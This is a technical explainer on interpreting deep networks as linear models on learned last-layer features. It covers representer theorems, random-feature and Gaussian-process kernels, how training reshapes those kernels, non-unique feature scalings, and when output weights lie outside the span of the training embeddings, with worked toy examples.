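# Interpreting deep networks as linear models on learned last-layer features

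## What does it mean to call a deep network a linear model on learned features?

A deep neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear operation to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model has billions of these weights, and a reader can't tell from them why a given input led to a given output, so researchers often call deep networks black boxes. A linear model is much easier to follow because it multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the products, which makes each feature's contribution a single number.

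Most deep networks end in a linear model. Their last layer computes a weighted sum of features for each possible answer and outputs the sums as scores without applying a nonlinear function. The earlier layers compute these features from the pixels or words of the input, and training shapes the features along with the weights in the sums.

### The split into features and weights

Write φ(x) for the vector of activations that the last hidden layer produces for an input x. This vector is the embedding of x, and it has ℓ coordinates. (Writers on language models also use "embedding" for the vector that represents a token at the input, which is a different object.) The last layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix W, which has one row w for each class, and adds a vector of constants b:

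f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

The entries of f(x) are the logits, one score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The equation is an identity, so it holds exactly for any weights, trained or random. All of the network's nonlinearity is in φ. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide networks this way and note that the feature part can be arbitrarily deep or can simply return its input. If it returns its input, f is an ordinary linear classifier.

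A toy network shows the steps. It has two inputs, three hidden units and three classes (cat, dog and bird). Each hidden unit adds or subtracts the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero:

φ(x) = (max(0, x₁ + x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₁ − x₂))

The input x = (1.5, 0.5) has the embedding (2, 0, 1). Let the rows of W be (1, −1, 0.5) for cat, (0.5, 1, 0) for dog and (−1, 0, 1) for bird, and let b = (0, 0.5, 0). The logits are then:

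- cat: 1·2 − 1·0 + 0.5·1 + 0 = 2.5
- dog: 0.5·2 + 1·0 + 0·1 + 0.5 = 1.5
- bird: −1·2 + 0·0 + 1·1 + 0 = −1

Their exponentials are 12.18, 4.48 and 0.37, which add up to 17.03, so the probabilities are 0.715, 0.263 and 0.022. If the input is −x instead of x, the toy network's embedding is (0, 1, 0) and the cat logit changes from 2.5 to −1. A linear function of x would give −2.5, but the hidden units discard negative values.

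The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a feature's weight for one class should be read relative to its weights for the others. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that subtracting the same vector from every row of W changes all the logits by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged, so the predictions do not determine the individual rows. In the toy network, the third feature adds 0.5 to the cat logit and 1 to the bird logit, so it shifts the odds between the two towards bird even though its weight for cat is positive.

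### Image classifiers and language models

Early convolutional image classifiers flattened the feature maps of their last convolutional layer and passed them through several fully connected layers. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed a simpler ending, global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. The residual networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) end with this pooling step and one fully connected layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the 50-layer version, the last convolutional stage produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values, and the averages of these maps are the embedding. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) writes the class score of such a network as this weighted sum of pooled features, with b set to zero because it has little or no effect on classification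 performance. Networks of the older style can be split into an embedding and a linear model just as easily. VGG-19 ends in fully connected layers of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units, and the activations of the second of these are its embedding.

In a transformer language model, the input x is the whole text so far, and the "classes" are the tokens (words or word fragments) that could come next. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) describes the last steps for the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The final block outputs a vector r at the last position. A normalisation divides r by its overall scale s(r) and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight γ. Pythia uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, while Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which does not. The output matrix then maps the result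 to the logits.

The embedding has to be the vector after normalisation. Because s(r) depends on r, the logits are not a linear function of r, but they are an exactly linear function of the normalised vector. LayerNorm usually also adds a learned constant vector β. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that, in GPT-2, the dot product of β with a token's output row does not depend on the text. This dot product can serve as b.

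One can count γ as part of φ or, like Xu, fold it into W. The logits are the same either way, but the dot products between embeddings differ, so any similarity measure computed from the embeddings depends on the choice.

The sizes for the residual network follow from the architecture that He and colleagues describe, and those for the language models come from Xu:

| Network | Last step before W | Coordinates ℓ | Rows of W |
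|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | average pooling | 2,048 | 1,000 |
| Pythia-1B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 50,304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 128,256 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 151,936 |

Some models have tied weights, which means that the row for a token in the output matrix W is also the vector that represents that token at the input. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes one with a readout of 768 by 50,257.

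### Architectures that do not fit

The identity fails when something nonlinear comes between W and the logits. Google's Gemma 2, the best-known example, replaces each final logit with 30·tanh(logit/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30 (*Gemma 2* technical report, 2024). A raw score (the logit before this step) of 10 becomes 9.6, and a raw score of 30 becomes 22.8. This preserves the ranking of the tokens, but the contributions from individual features add up to the raw score, not the number that enters the softmax. An analyst can still apply the linear form to the raw scores, though the result explains something slightly different from the output.

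*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measures how much the cap matters in experiments that alter a model's hidden state and predict the result with a linear approximation. Removing only the cap eliminated most of the difference between Gemma 2 and the other models. Some of the difference remained, and the final normalisation also makes the raw logits change nonlinearly with the hidden state.

Such caps are not standard in current models. Kadav and colleagues tested seven output heads, from models including Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, and only Gemma 4's had one. Models that average several softmax distributions also don't fit the linear form, because in general no single set of logits linear in φ(x) reproduces the average.

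### Similarity, span and projection

Linear models can also be described in terms of their training examples. Suppose the toy network has n = 2 training examples, x₁ = (0.5, 0.5) and x₂ = (0, 1), with embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). In the table, Φ is the matrix whose rows are the training embeddings, G⁺ is the inverse of G (or the pseudoinverse, if G has no inverse), and J is the training objective.

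| Term | Definition | In the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | K(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z) | K(x₁, x₂) = 1 |
| Gram matrix | Gᵢⱼ = K(xᵢ, xⱼ) | rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) |
| Span of the training embeddings | all vectors α₁φ(x₁) + … + αₙφ(xₙ) | all vectors with third coordinate 0 |
| Orthogonal projection onto the span | Pw = ΦᵀG⁺Φw | the cat row (1, −1, 0.5) becomes (1, −1, 0) |
| L2 penalty | λ‖W‖² = λ × the sum of all squared weights | 5.5λ |
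| Stationary point | ∇J(W) = 0 | for J(w) = (w − 1)² + λw², the point w = 1/(1 + λ) |

The kernel measures how similar two inputs' last-layer embeddings are. The projection Pw is the point closest to w in the span of the training embeddings, and the remainder w − Pw is orthogonal to all of them. For the cat row, the remainder is (0, 0, 0.5). It adds nothing to the cat logit of either training example, but it adds 0.5 to the cat logit of the test input (1.5, 0.5), whose embedding has a third coordinate of 1.

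### The classical representer theorem

When is there no remainder? George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba gave the original answer in 1971, for squared error and a quadratic penalty. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to a much larger class of problems. In the notation above, with φ held fixed, their theorem concerns a weight vector w that minimises the sum of a loss and a penalty. It has two conditions:

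1. The loss depends on w only through the predictions at the training points.
2. The penalty is a strictly increasing function of the norm ‖w‖.

Every minimiser then lies in the span of the training embeddings. There are coefficients α₁, …, αₙ such that

w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), and therefore w·φ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x)

The proof splits w into its projection Pw and a remainder v. Since v is orthogonal to every training embedding, removing it changes no training prediction and so, by the first condition, leaves the loss unchanged. By Pythagoras, ‖w‖² = ‖Pw‖² + ‖v‖², so removing a nonzero v strictly lowers the penalty. Any minimiser must therefore have v = 0. In the toy network, removing the cat row's remainder reduces the row's squared norm from 2.25 to 2 without changing the training predictions, so the original row cannot minimise any training objective of this form.

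The first condition is weak. Schölkopf and colleagues allow losses that are not convex, that couple several training points, or that become infinite when a prediction violates a hard constraint. An unpenalised constant such as b is also allowed and appears as an extra term. The second condition matters more. If the penalty can stay flat as the norm grows, some minimiser still lies in the span, but others may lie outside it. *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* (Dinuzzo and Schölkopf, 2012) extends a converse result for differentiable penalties: within certain classes of problems, the theorem holds for every data set only if the penalty is a nondecreasing function of the norm. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which many practitioners use to obtain sparse models, is not a function of this norm.

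Applying the theorem to a deep network takes some care because the theorem treats φ as given, whereas training chooses φ and W together. One can freeze φ at its final value and apply the theorem to the last layer alone, but only if W minimises an objective with a suitable penalty. As Yeh and colleagues remark, finding a global minimum for a deep network is difficult, if not impossible, so results about trained networks tend to assume only a stationary point.

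### Two questions an explanation can answer

A person who asks why a network gave a certain output may want to know which features of the input were responsible, or which training examples were. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, distinguish feature-based from sample-based explanations in this way. Feature attribution scores the input features, and a hospital needs it to find out whether a classifier relied on the lesion or on a ruler next to it. Training-data attribution scores the training examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe it as apportioning credit and blame for a model's behaviour among the training instances, which is what an engineer needs when looking for mislabelled images.

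Because the last layer is linear, a logit can be split by feature or by training example. For the test input in the toy network, the features contribute 2, 0 and 0.5 to the cat logit of 2.5. The split by training example uses the projected cat row (1, −1, 0), which equals 2φ(x₁) − φ(x₂). The test input has a kernel value of 2 with both training examples, so the first contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and the second contributes −1 × 2 = −2. The remaining 0.5 comes from neither example. Representer point selection, the method of Yeh and colleagues, relies on splitting logits by training example.

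The coefficients αᵢ describe how a finished weight vector decomposes, but neither sum shows how the model would change if the training data changed. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that one common way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it and see how the model changes. Deleting it and retraining would alter φ as well as W, and determining the exact effect of one example on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case. The neural tangent kernel, which compares inputs through the gradients of all the network's parameters, is one attempt to take the earlier layers into account.

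### Why the identity alone explains little

The equation f(x) = Wφ(x) + b holds for every network of this shape, trained or untrained, so it cannot be used to distinguish a network that has learned something sensible from one that has memorised noise. In an extreme case, *Network In Network* sends its pooled features straight to the softmax. *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) observes that removing the last layer in this way amounts to setting W to the identity matrix and b to zero. The features are then the logits themselves, so calling the network "linear in its features" adds no information.

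Most of the computation also happens before the linear last layer. The largest *Gemma 2* model has about 1.2 billion parameters in its matrix of token vectors and 26 billion elsewhere. Even in the linear part, the size of a change in the logits can be a poor guide to its effect on the prediction. In ten open-weight language models, Xu altered the normalised final state along the 5 per cent of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predicted distribution several times as much on average, because the few most plausible tokens differ along those directions.

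The main difficulty is interpreting φ. In the toy network, anyone can see that the first feature is the sum of the two inputs. In a 50-layer residual network, we might find, for example, that coordinate 1,304 contributed 2.1 to the logit for "barn". Finding out what in the photograph raised that coordinate requires analysing all the layers before it, which is nearly the whole of the original problem.

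## What kernel does the last hidden layer define, and when are its features random?

Before training, a network's hidden weights are random, so its last hidden layer computes random features φ(x) of the input x. The kernel K(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z) depends on those weights, but in a wide layer it hardly changes from one random draw to the next, and for ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) it has a simple formula. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the kernel of the final embeddings the "conjugate kernel", whether or not the network has been trained.

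### One layer of random ReLU units

Take one hidden layer of ℓ ReLU units. Unit j has a weight vector vⱼ whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and it outputs max(0, vⱼ·x). Dividing K by ℓ gives an average over the units:

K(x, z)/ℓ = (1/ℓ) Σⱼ max(0, vⱼ·x) max(0, vⱼ·z)

The terms are independent and share one distribution, so the average approaches the expected value of a single term as ℓ grows. In 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, solved the integral for this expected value. With θ for the angle between x and z, the limit is

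(1/2π) ‖x‖ ‖z‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

This is the arc-cosine kernel (Cho and Saul's version is twice as large). For two identical inputs, it equals half the input's squared length, because a random unit is active half the time. For opposite inputs, it is zero, because no unit is active for both.

The two training inputs of the toy network, (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), have lengths 0.707 and 1 and are 45 degrees apart. If random units replaced the toy network's three hidden units, the limit would be 0.707 × (0.707 + 2.356 × 0.707)/6.283 = 0.267. Another of Cho and Saul's formulas gives the product from a single unit a standard deviation of 0.65 around this value, so the average over 100 units is typically off by 0.065, and the average over 10,000 units by 0.0065.

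*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) proposed training a linear model on random features as a substitute for kernel methods that takes less computation, since a kernel method's Gram matrix becomes unmanageable on large data sets. Rahimi and Recht started from a kernel, such as the Gaussian, and built random features whose dot product approximates it. Each feature is the cosine or sine of a random projection of the input. With D projections, the probability that the approximation for a given pair of inputs is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−Dε²/2).

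On a census data set of 32,000 people, a linear model on 500 such projections had an error of 14.9 per cent after 9 seconds, against 15.1 per cent after 7 minutes for an exact kernel method. On a forest-cover data set, the same kind of features had an error of 11.6 per cent against 2.2 per cent, even with 5,000 projections.

The classical representer theorem applies directly to random features because φ is fixed. If the last layer minimises a loss plus an L2 penalty, its weights lie in the span of the training embeddings.

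### Many random layers

Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended the calculation to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017). Each unit in a deeper layer adds up weighted contributions from many independent units below it, so the sum is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. The joint distribution of the unit's weighted sums for two inputs x and z depends only on their variances and covariance. Those three numbers are enough to compute the corresponding numbers one layer up.

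Write Kˡ for the covariance of the weighted sums after l hidden layers, d for the number of input coordinates, σ_w² for the variance of the weights (scaled by the width of the layer) and σ_b² for the variance of the constants. Then

K⁰(x, z) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·z)/d

Kˡ(x, z) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(z, z)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where cos θ is Kˡ⁻¹(x, z) divided by the square root in the formula. Each layer applies the arc-cosine kernel to the result of the layer below. For a network with L hidden layers, subtracting σ_b² from K^L and dividing by σ_w² gives the limit of the last-layer kernel K/ℓ.

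In the limit of infinite width, the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in 1994. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, while *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats layers that widen together.

Depth makes this kernel less informative. Two inputs at 45 degrees have a cosine of 0.707. If σ_b is zero, the cosine between their embeddings is 0.755 after one layer, 0.792 after two and 0.919 after ten. Eventually all embeddings point the same way, and Lee and colleagues find that this happens in ReLU networks for every choice of the two variances. As it happens, the differences between kernel values that distinguish inputs shrink, and accuracy falls to chance once they are too small for the computer to represent.

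At moderate depth the random kernel did surprisingly well. Lee and colleagues used it for exact Bayesian regression on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and classified 55.7 per cent of the test images correctly, against 53.1 per cent for the best trained ReLU network in the comparison. They saw no clear advantage from learning features. But all their networks were fully connected, and the residual networks of He and colleagues had already passed 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the result is better read as evidence about fully connected networks than about trained features in general.

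### How training moves the kernel

Once gradient descent updates the hidden layers, φ depends on the training inputs and their labels. It is therefore a random feature map only at initialisation, or if the hidden layers stay frozen at their random values. Most theories of how training changes the kernel track its spectrum, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. These measure how far the training embeddings spread along perpendicular directions. A few large eigenvalues mean that most of the variation lies in a few directions.

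When the hidden layers are frozen, the spectrum of the last-layer kernel K can't change. *Spectral Reach* (2026) makes this point about the neural tangent kernel, and it also applies to K. The gradient of a logit with respect to its own weight row w is φ(x), so when only the last layer trains, the logit's tangent kernel is K plus a constant from the bias b. When all layers train, *Spectral Reach* finds that the tangent kernel's spectrum keeps changing in a way that supports further learning.

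Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, work out the change exactly for one large gradient step. Their inputs are normally distributed in d dimensions, and the label depends on the input only through its component along one unit vector u, plus noise. A two-layer network starts with random weights, takes the step on its hidden layer and then fits its last layer by ridge regression on fresh data. If k₀ is the kernel before the step, the kernel afterwards is approximately

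k₁(x, z) = k₀(Γ^½x, Γ^½z), with Γ = A·I + B·uuᵀ

Here A and B are positive numbers that depend on the step size and the data. The new kernel is the old one applied to inputs stretched along u, the direction that determines the label. Suppose u is the first axis, A = 1 and B = 3, which doubles lengths along u. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same component along u and opposite components along the second axis. Before the step, their embeddings have a cosine of 0.32. The stretch turns the inputs into (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine rises to 0.68.

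For ReLU units, Lobo and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue of the linear function u·x goes from λ to Aλ + B/4d, while the eigenvalues of linear functions perpendicular to u are only multiplied by A. The eigenvalues still decay at the same rate, so the features don't lose any function entirely. The theorem covers a single training step on artificial data. In a simulation with 300 dimensions, a trained network had to learn u from the data, while the stretched kernel had it built in, but the network's test error approached the kernel's as the training set grew.

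Linear networks, which have no activation functions, allow similar calculations. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) expands the kernel after one step into the initial kernel plus terms containing a label-dependent function F. One of these terms is proportional to F(x)F(z), so it makes two inputs more similar when F has the same sign for both. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) follows a two-layer linear network throughout training. Its spectrum initially decays like that of the inputs, and the directions with the largest eigenvalues come to reflect the task's structure before the others.

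A model by Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, covers the end of training as well as the beginning. They treat the training embeddings as free variables, put L2 penalties of strength λ on W and μ on the embeddings, and assume that W adjusts much faster than the embeddings. The Gram matrix G then changes according to

dG/dt = RŶᵀ + ŶRᵀ − 2μG

where Ŷ holds the current predictions and, for squared loss, R holds the remaining errors. Two examples become more similar when the error on one points in the same direction as the prediction for the other, and the last term shrinks everything else. For a single example with label y, λ = 1 and μ = 0.25, the kernel value settles at 1 if y = 1, but decays to zero if y is below 0.5 in size. Weak signals disappear from the features altogether.

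At a steady state, μφ(xᵢ) = Wᵀrᵢ, where rᵢ is the error vector of example i. Every training embedding is then a weighted sum of the rows of W, so the rank of G can't exceed the number of classes. This result is related to neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class converge to a single point. The argument requires a penalty on the embeddings themselves, which ordinary weight decay imposes only indirectly, but it doesn't require W to adjust quickly. For a language model the bound adds nothing, because the number of coordinates already limits the rank and is far smaller than the number of output tokens.

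In language models, last-layer features change in a less orderly way during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes the covariance of last-layer embeddings at many checkpoints of the open OLMo-2 and Pythia models. It summarises the eigenvalues by their effective rank, which is the exponential of their entropy after they are scaled to sum to 1. Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2, while scaled eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38.

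The effective rank fell sharply while the learning rate was still ramping up. It then grew two- to threefold as the models learned the statistics of short word sequences, and later shrank again while their accuracy on factual questions improved. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. Two other groups' training runs fit this pattern at least partly. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports the expansion and later compression in language pretraining, and *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports the early collapse in a randomly initialised model trained on time series.

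The kernel changes again after pretraining. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on instructions or human preferences raised the effective rank, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered it. Kernel values from a base model therefore don't apply to the chat model built on it.

In one of their tests, keeping only the ten directions of greatest variance in OLMo-2-7B's embeddings cut its accuracy on science questions from 0.970 to 0.155, but removing those ten and keeping the rest left accuracy at 0.966. The directions that contribute most to the differences in K were almost unnecessary for this task, so two texts can have similar embeddings for reasons that hardly affect the answer.

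### The same function with a different kernel

Even for a finished network, the function doesn't determine the kernel. Take any invertible ℓ by ℓ matrix A, and replace φ by Aφ and W by WA⁻¹. Since

WA⁻¹Aφ(x) + b = Wφ(x) + b

every output stays the same for every input. The kernel, however, becomes

K_A(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀAᵀAφ(z)

Suppose applying A to the embeddings only rescales the kernel, so that K_A = cK for some constant c > 0. Then φ(x)ᵀ(AᵀA − cI)φ(z) = 0 for all x and z. If the embeddings span all ℓ dimensions, then AᵀA = cI, so A is √c times an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). Any other A changes some similarities relative to others.

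A test embedding (1, 1) and two training embeddings, (2, 0) and (0, 1), show the effect. Suppose A multiplies the second coordinate by 3, and the class weights w = (1, 3) become (1, 1).

| | Original | Second coordinate × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Test embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Training embeddings | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 3) |
| K with the test embedding | 2 and 1 | 2 and 9 |
| Cosine with the test embedding | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.95 |
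| Test logit | 4 | 4 |

The two networks are the same function, but a different training example is more similar in each. This matters for explanations by example. Tsai and colleagues prove that any such explanation satisfying a short list of axioms scores each training example as a coefficient times a kernel similarity, but the axioms don't determine the kernel, so the user has to choose it.

Rescaling can change each training example's share of the logit as well as the similarities. Suppose the training embeddings are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and w = (1, 1). A test example with embedding (1, 1) then has a logit of 2, and the two training examples contribute 0 and 2. After the same rescaling, they contribute 0.89 and 1.11.

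### What restricts the choice

An analyst can apply any A to stored embeddings, but the network's earlier layers can produce Aφ(x) only for some A. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) studies which A one can obtain by changing only the linear map in front of an elementwise activation function. For common activation functions, A must be a permutation of the coordinates times a diagonal matrix, and for ReLU the diagonal entries can be any positive numbers. This rules out general rotations, which wouldn't have changed K anyway, but it allows the rescaling in the example. Because max(0, 3a) = 3max(0, a), one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3 without changing the network's output. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) writes out this compensation for whole layers.

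Weight decay restricts these rescalings because it penalizes the sum of squared weights. Suppose a ReLU unit's incoming weights have norm 2 and its outgoing weights have norm 0.5, which contributes 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 to that sum. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones reduces the contribution to 2 without changing the function. At a minimum, every active unit has incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm (if the penalty is equally strong on both), and rescaling any of these units would increase the penalty. A network may not have reached this balance if training stops early.

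The kernel depends on the kind of penalty used in training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, examine linear recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. With a separate L2 penalty on each set of vectors, the solution is unique up to rotation. With a penalty on the product of the two sets, which is equivalent to a form of dropout on the inputs, any diagonal rescaling of the solution is equally good. In one extreme case, a choice of rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. Weight decay selects one kernel by favoring small weights, and the paper leaves open whether the unique solution gives the best similarities.

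Cosine similarity removes an overall scale and stops a training example from looking similar merely because its embedding is long. It doesn't remove unequal scaling of the coordinates, as the table shows. It also discards lengths that the logit depends on, so if cosines replace the kernel values, their sum weighted by the coefficients computed for K no longer equals the logit.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, argues that the remedy is to normalise embeddings during training. If every embedding must have length 1, an unequal rescaling will usually violate the constraint. Normalising after training is too late because the arbitrary scales have already affected the angles. Bouhsine's proof goes too far in claiming that unequal rescaling violates the constraint for all embeddings that don't lie in a smaller subspace. For example, the embeddings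 (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5.

The normalisation in language models is weaker still, because the learned weights γ that follow it can rescale each coordinate separately.

Some similarity measures avoid the problem. Steck and colleagues suggest comparing the model's reconstructed outputs instead of its embeddings, which for a classifier would mean comparing logits. Another option is φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z), where the rows of Φ are the training embeddings and span all ℓ dimensions. Every invertible A cancels out of this expression. In the table's example, it gives 0.5 and 1 both before and after the rescaling. However, it magnifies directions in which the training embeddings barely vary, whether those directions carry information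 or noise.

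## When do the last-layer weights lie outside the span of the training embeddings?

The expression φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z), which does not change when the features are rescaled, exists only if the training embeddings span all ℓ dimensions. When they do, every vector with ℓ coordinates is a weighted sum of the embeddings, so every row w of W is in their span, whichever optimiser produced it.

The last-layer weights can lie outside the span of the training embeddings only if the embeddings don't span the whole embedding space. This must happen when there are fewer training examples than embedding dimensions. For example, the embeddings of 500 images span at most 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in a 50-layer residual network's embedding space. It also happens when a ReLU unit outputs zero on every training example, which removes one dimension from the span however large the data set is. Even when every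 unit is active, the embeddings can span only a few dimensions, for instance if the earlier layers map all images of a class to the same point.

Tsai and colleagues write that a model typically lies in the span defined by its training examples, so the examples' contributions add up exactly to the output. This is likely for a residual network trained on all of ImageNet, because more than a million image embeddings can easily span a space with far fewer dimensions. The condition needs checking for a classifier fine-tuned on a few hundred texts, with one embedding per text.

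### A three-dimensional example

Suppose a network has two training examples with embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). One class has weights w = (2, −1, 3) and bias b = 0, and a test input has embedding (1, 1, 0.5). The training embeddings span all vectors whose third coordinate is zero, so w splits as follows.

| Part of w | First training logit | Second training logit | Test logit |
|---|---|---|---|
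| In the span: (2, −1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Out of the span: (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Whole: (2, −1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

The in-span part of the weights equals 3φ(x₁) − φ(x₂), so the two training examples contribute 3 and −2 to the test logit. The remaining 1.5, or 60 per cent of the logit, comes from the part of the weights outside the span. If the third weight were −3 instead of 3, the training logits and loss would be the same, but the test logit would be −0.5.

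The out-of-span component of the weights affects a prediction only if the test embedding also lies outside the span. For example, a test input with the embedding (1, 1, 0) would have a logit of 1 regardless of the third weight.

### How many directions are free in trained networks?

Changing the third weight in the example leaves every training output unchanged. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, November 2026) counts parameter edits of this kind in trained networks. The paper defines a flat ocean as a large convex region of parameter space where a network's outputs on a given data set stay exactly or nearly constant. The simplest such edits add to a layer's weights a matrix that gives zero when multiplied by any of the layer's inputs on that data set, and they can be arbitrarily large.

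For the output layer, these edits are the changes to W whose rows are orthogonal to every training embedding. Here b counts as one more weight, attached to a feature that always equals 1. If the embeddings extended with this feature have rank r, each class has ℓ + 1 − r free directions. The table gives the rank on 10,000 training images, except for the last network, where it gives an upper bound based on the number of dead units.

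| Network | Training images | ℓ + 1 | Rank r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | aerial photographs, 45 classes | 2,049 | 2,049 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | aerial photographs, 45 classes | 769 | 768 |
| Fully connected, 512 units per layer | handwritten digits | 513 | 36 and 43 in two runs |
| Fully connected, 128 units per layer | handwritten digits | 129 | at most 43 to 54 in three runs |

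In the residual network, every weight vector is in the span. In the transformer, the span lacks one dimension because the final LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before applying γ and β, so the quantities (φⱼ(x) − βⱼ)/γⱼ sum to zero for every input x. Adding t/γⱼ to each weight in a row, for any number t, and adjusting the constant b to compensate therefore changes no logit on any input, so an explanation can ignore a component in this direction. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it doesn't create this direction.

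Lanzillotta and Hofmann, however, trained the digit classifiers for 500 epochs, long after they had fitted the data. In the narrower network, none of the 128 units in the last hidden layer were dead at the start, 20 to 39 were dead when the training error had fallen to 0.1 per cent, and 75 to 86 were dead by the end.

Some of the free directions mattered for new inputs. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann added 10,000 test digits to the analysis of the narrower network, about 88 per cent of the output layer's free directions stayed free. Changing the weights along the other roughly 12 per cent would alter the logits of some test digits without affecting the original 10,000 images. Photographs of house numbers, which the network had not been trained on, removed about as many free directions.

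The hidden layers had even more freedom. In the same network, about 63 per cent of the parameter directions in the second hidden layer and 91 per cent in the third had no effect on the training outputs as long as no ReLU unit switched on or off. Most of this freedom came from units that are active on few images, because a change to such a unit's incoming weights only has to preserve the outputs on those images. The training outputs therefore leave much of φ undetermined, as well as parts of W.

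These counts give the number of dimensions available for an out-of-span component, but they don't measure how much of the trained W lies outside the span. A network could have 477 free dimensions per class and trained weights with no component in any of them.

### Directions with almost no variance

A language model computes an embedding at every position of its training text, so it has billions or trillions of training embeddings in a space of a few thousand dimensions. They almost certainly span the space, apart from any direction that a LayerNorm removes. Strictly speaking, then, no row of W has a component outside the span that could affect the model's output.

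A direction can be only barely in the span, however. Add a third training example with the embedding (1, 1, 0.001) to the three-dimensional example. The embeddings now span all three dimensions, and

w = 3φ(x₁) − 3001φ(x₂) + 3000φ(x₃)

The contributions of 3, −6,002 and 6,001.5 add up to the test logit of 2.5. But they aren't useful to a reader, because the two huge ones come from nearly identical examples and almost cancel.

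The singular values of Φ are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues. If w has a component c along a direction with singular value s, the vector of coefficients must have a length of at least c/s. For a large language model, it is therefore useful to ask how much of w lies along directions with very small singular values.

An analyst can't assume that low-variance directions are noise. In the test by Li and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B relied on directions outside the ten with the most variance to answer science questions. The effective rank, their summary measure, doesn't show how far down the spectrum the useful directions go.

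### What keeps the weights in the span

Whether the weights use the room that the embeddings leave depends on training. Let rᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the logit of one class. Since that logit is w·φ(xᵢ) + b, the chain rule gives the gradient of the average loss as

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢφ(xᵢ)

The gradient of the loss with respect to w is a weighted sum of training embeddings. If w starts at zero and φ is frozen, every step of gradient descent therefore keeps w in their span. This also holds for random batches, any learning-rate schedule, and momentum, which only averages past gradients.

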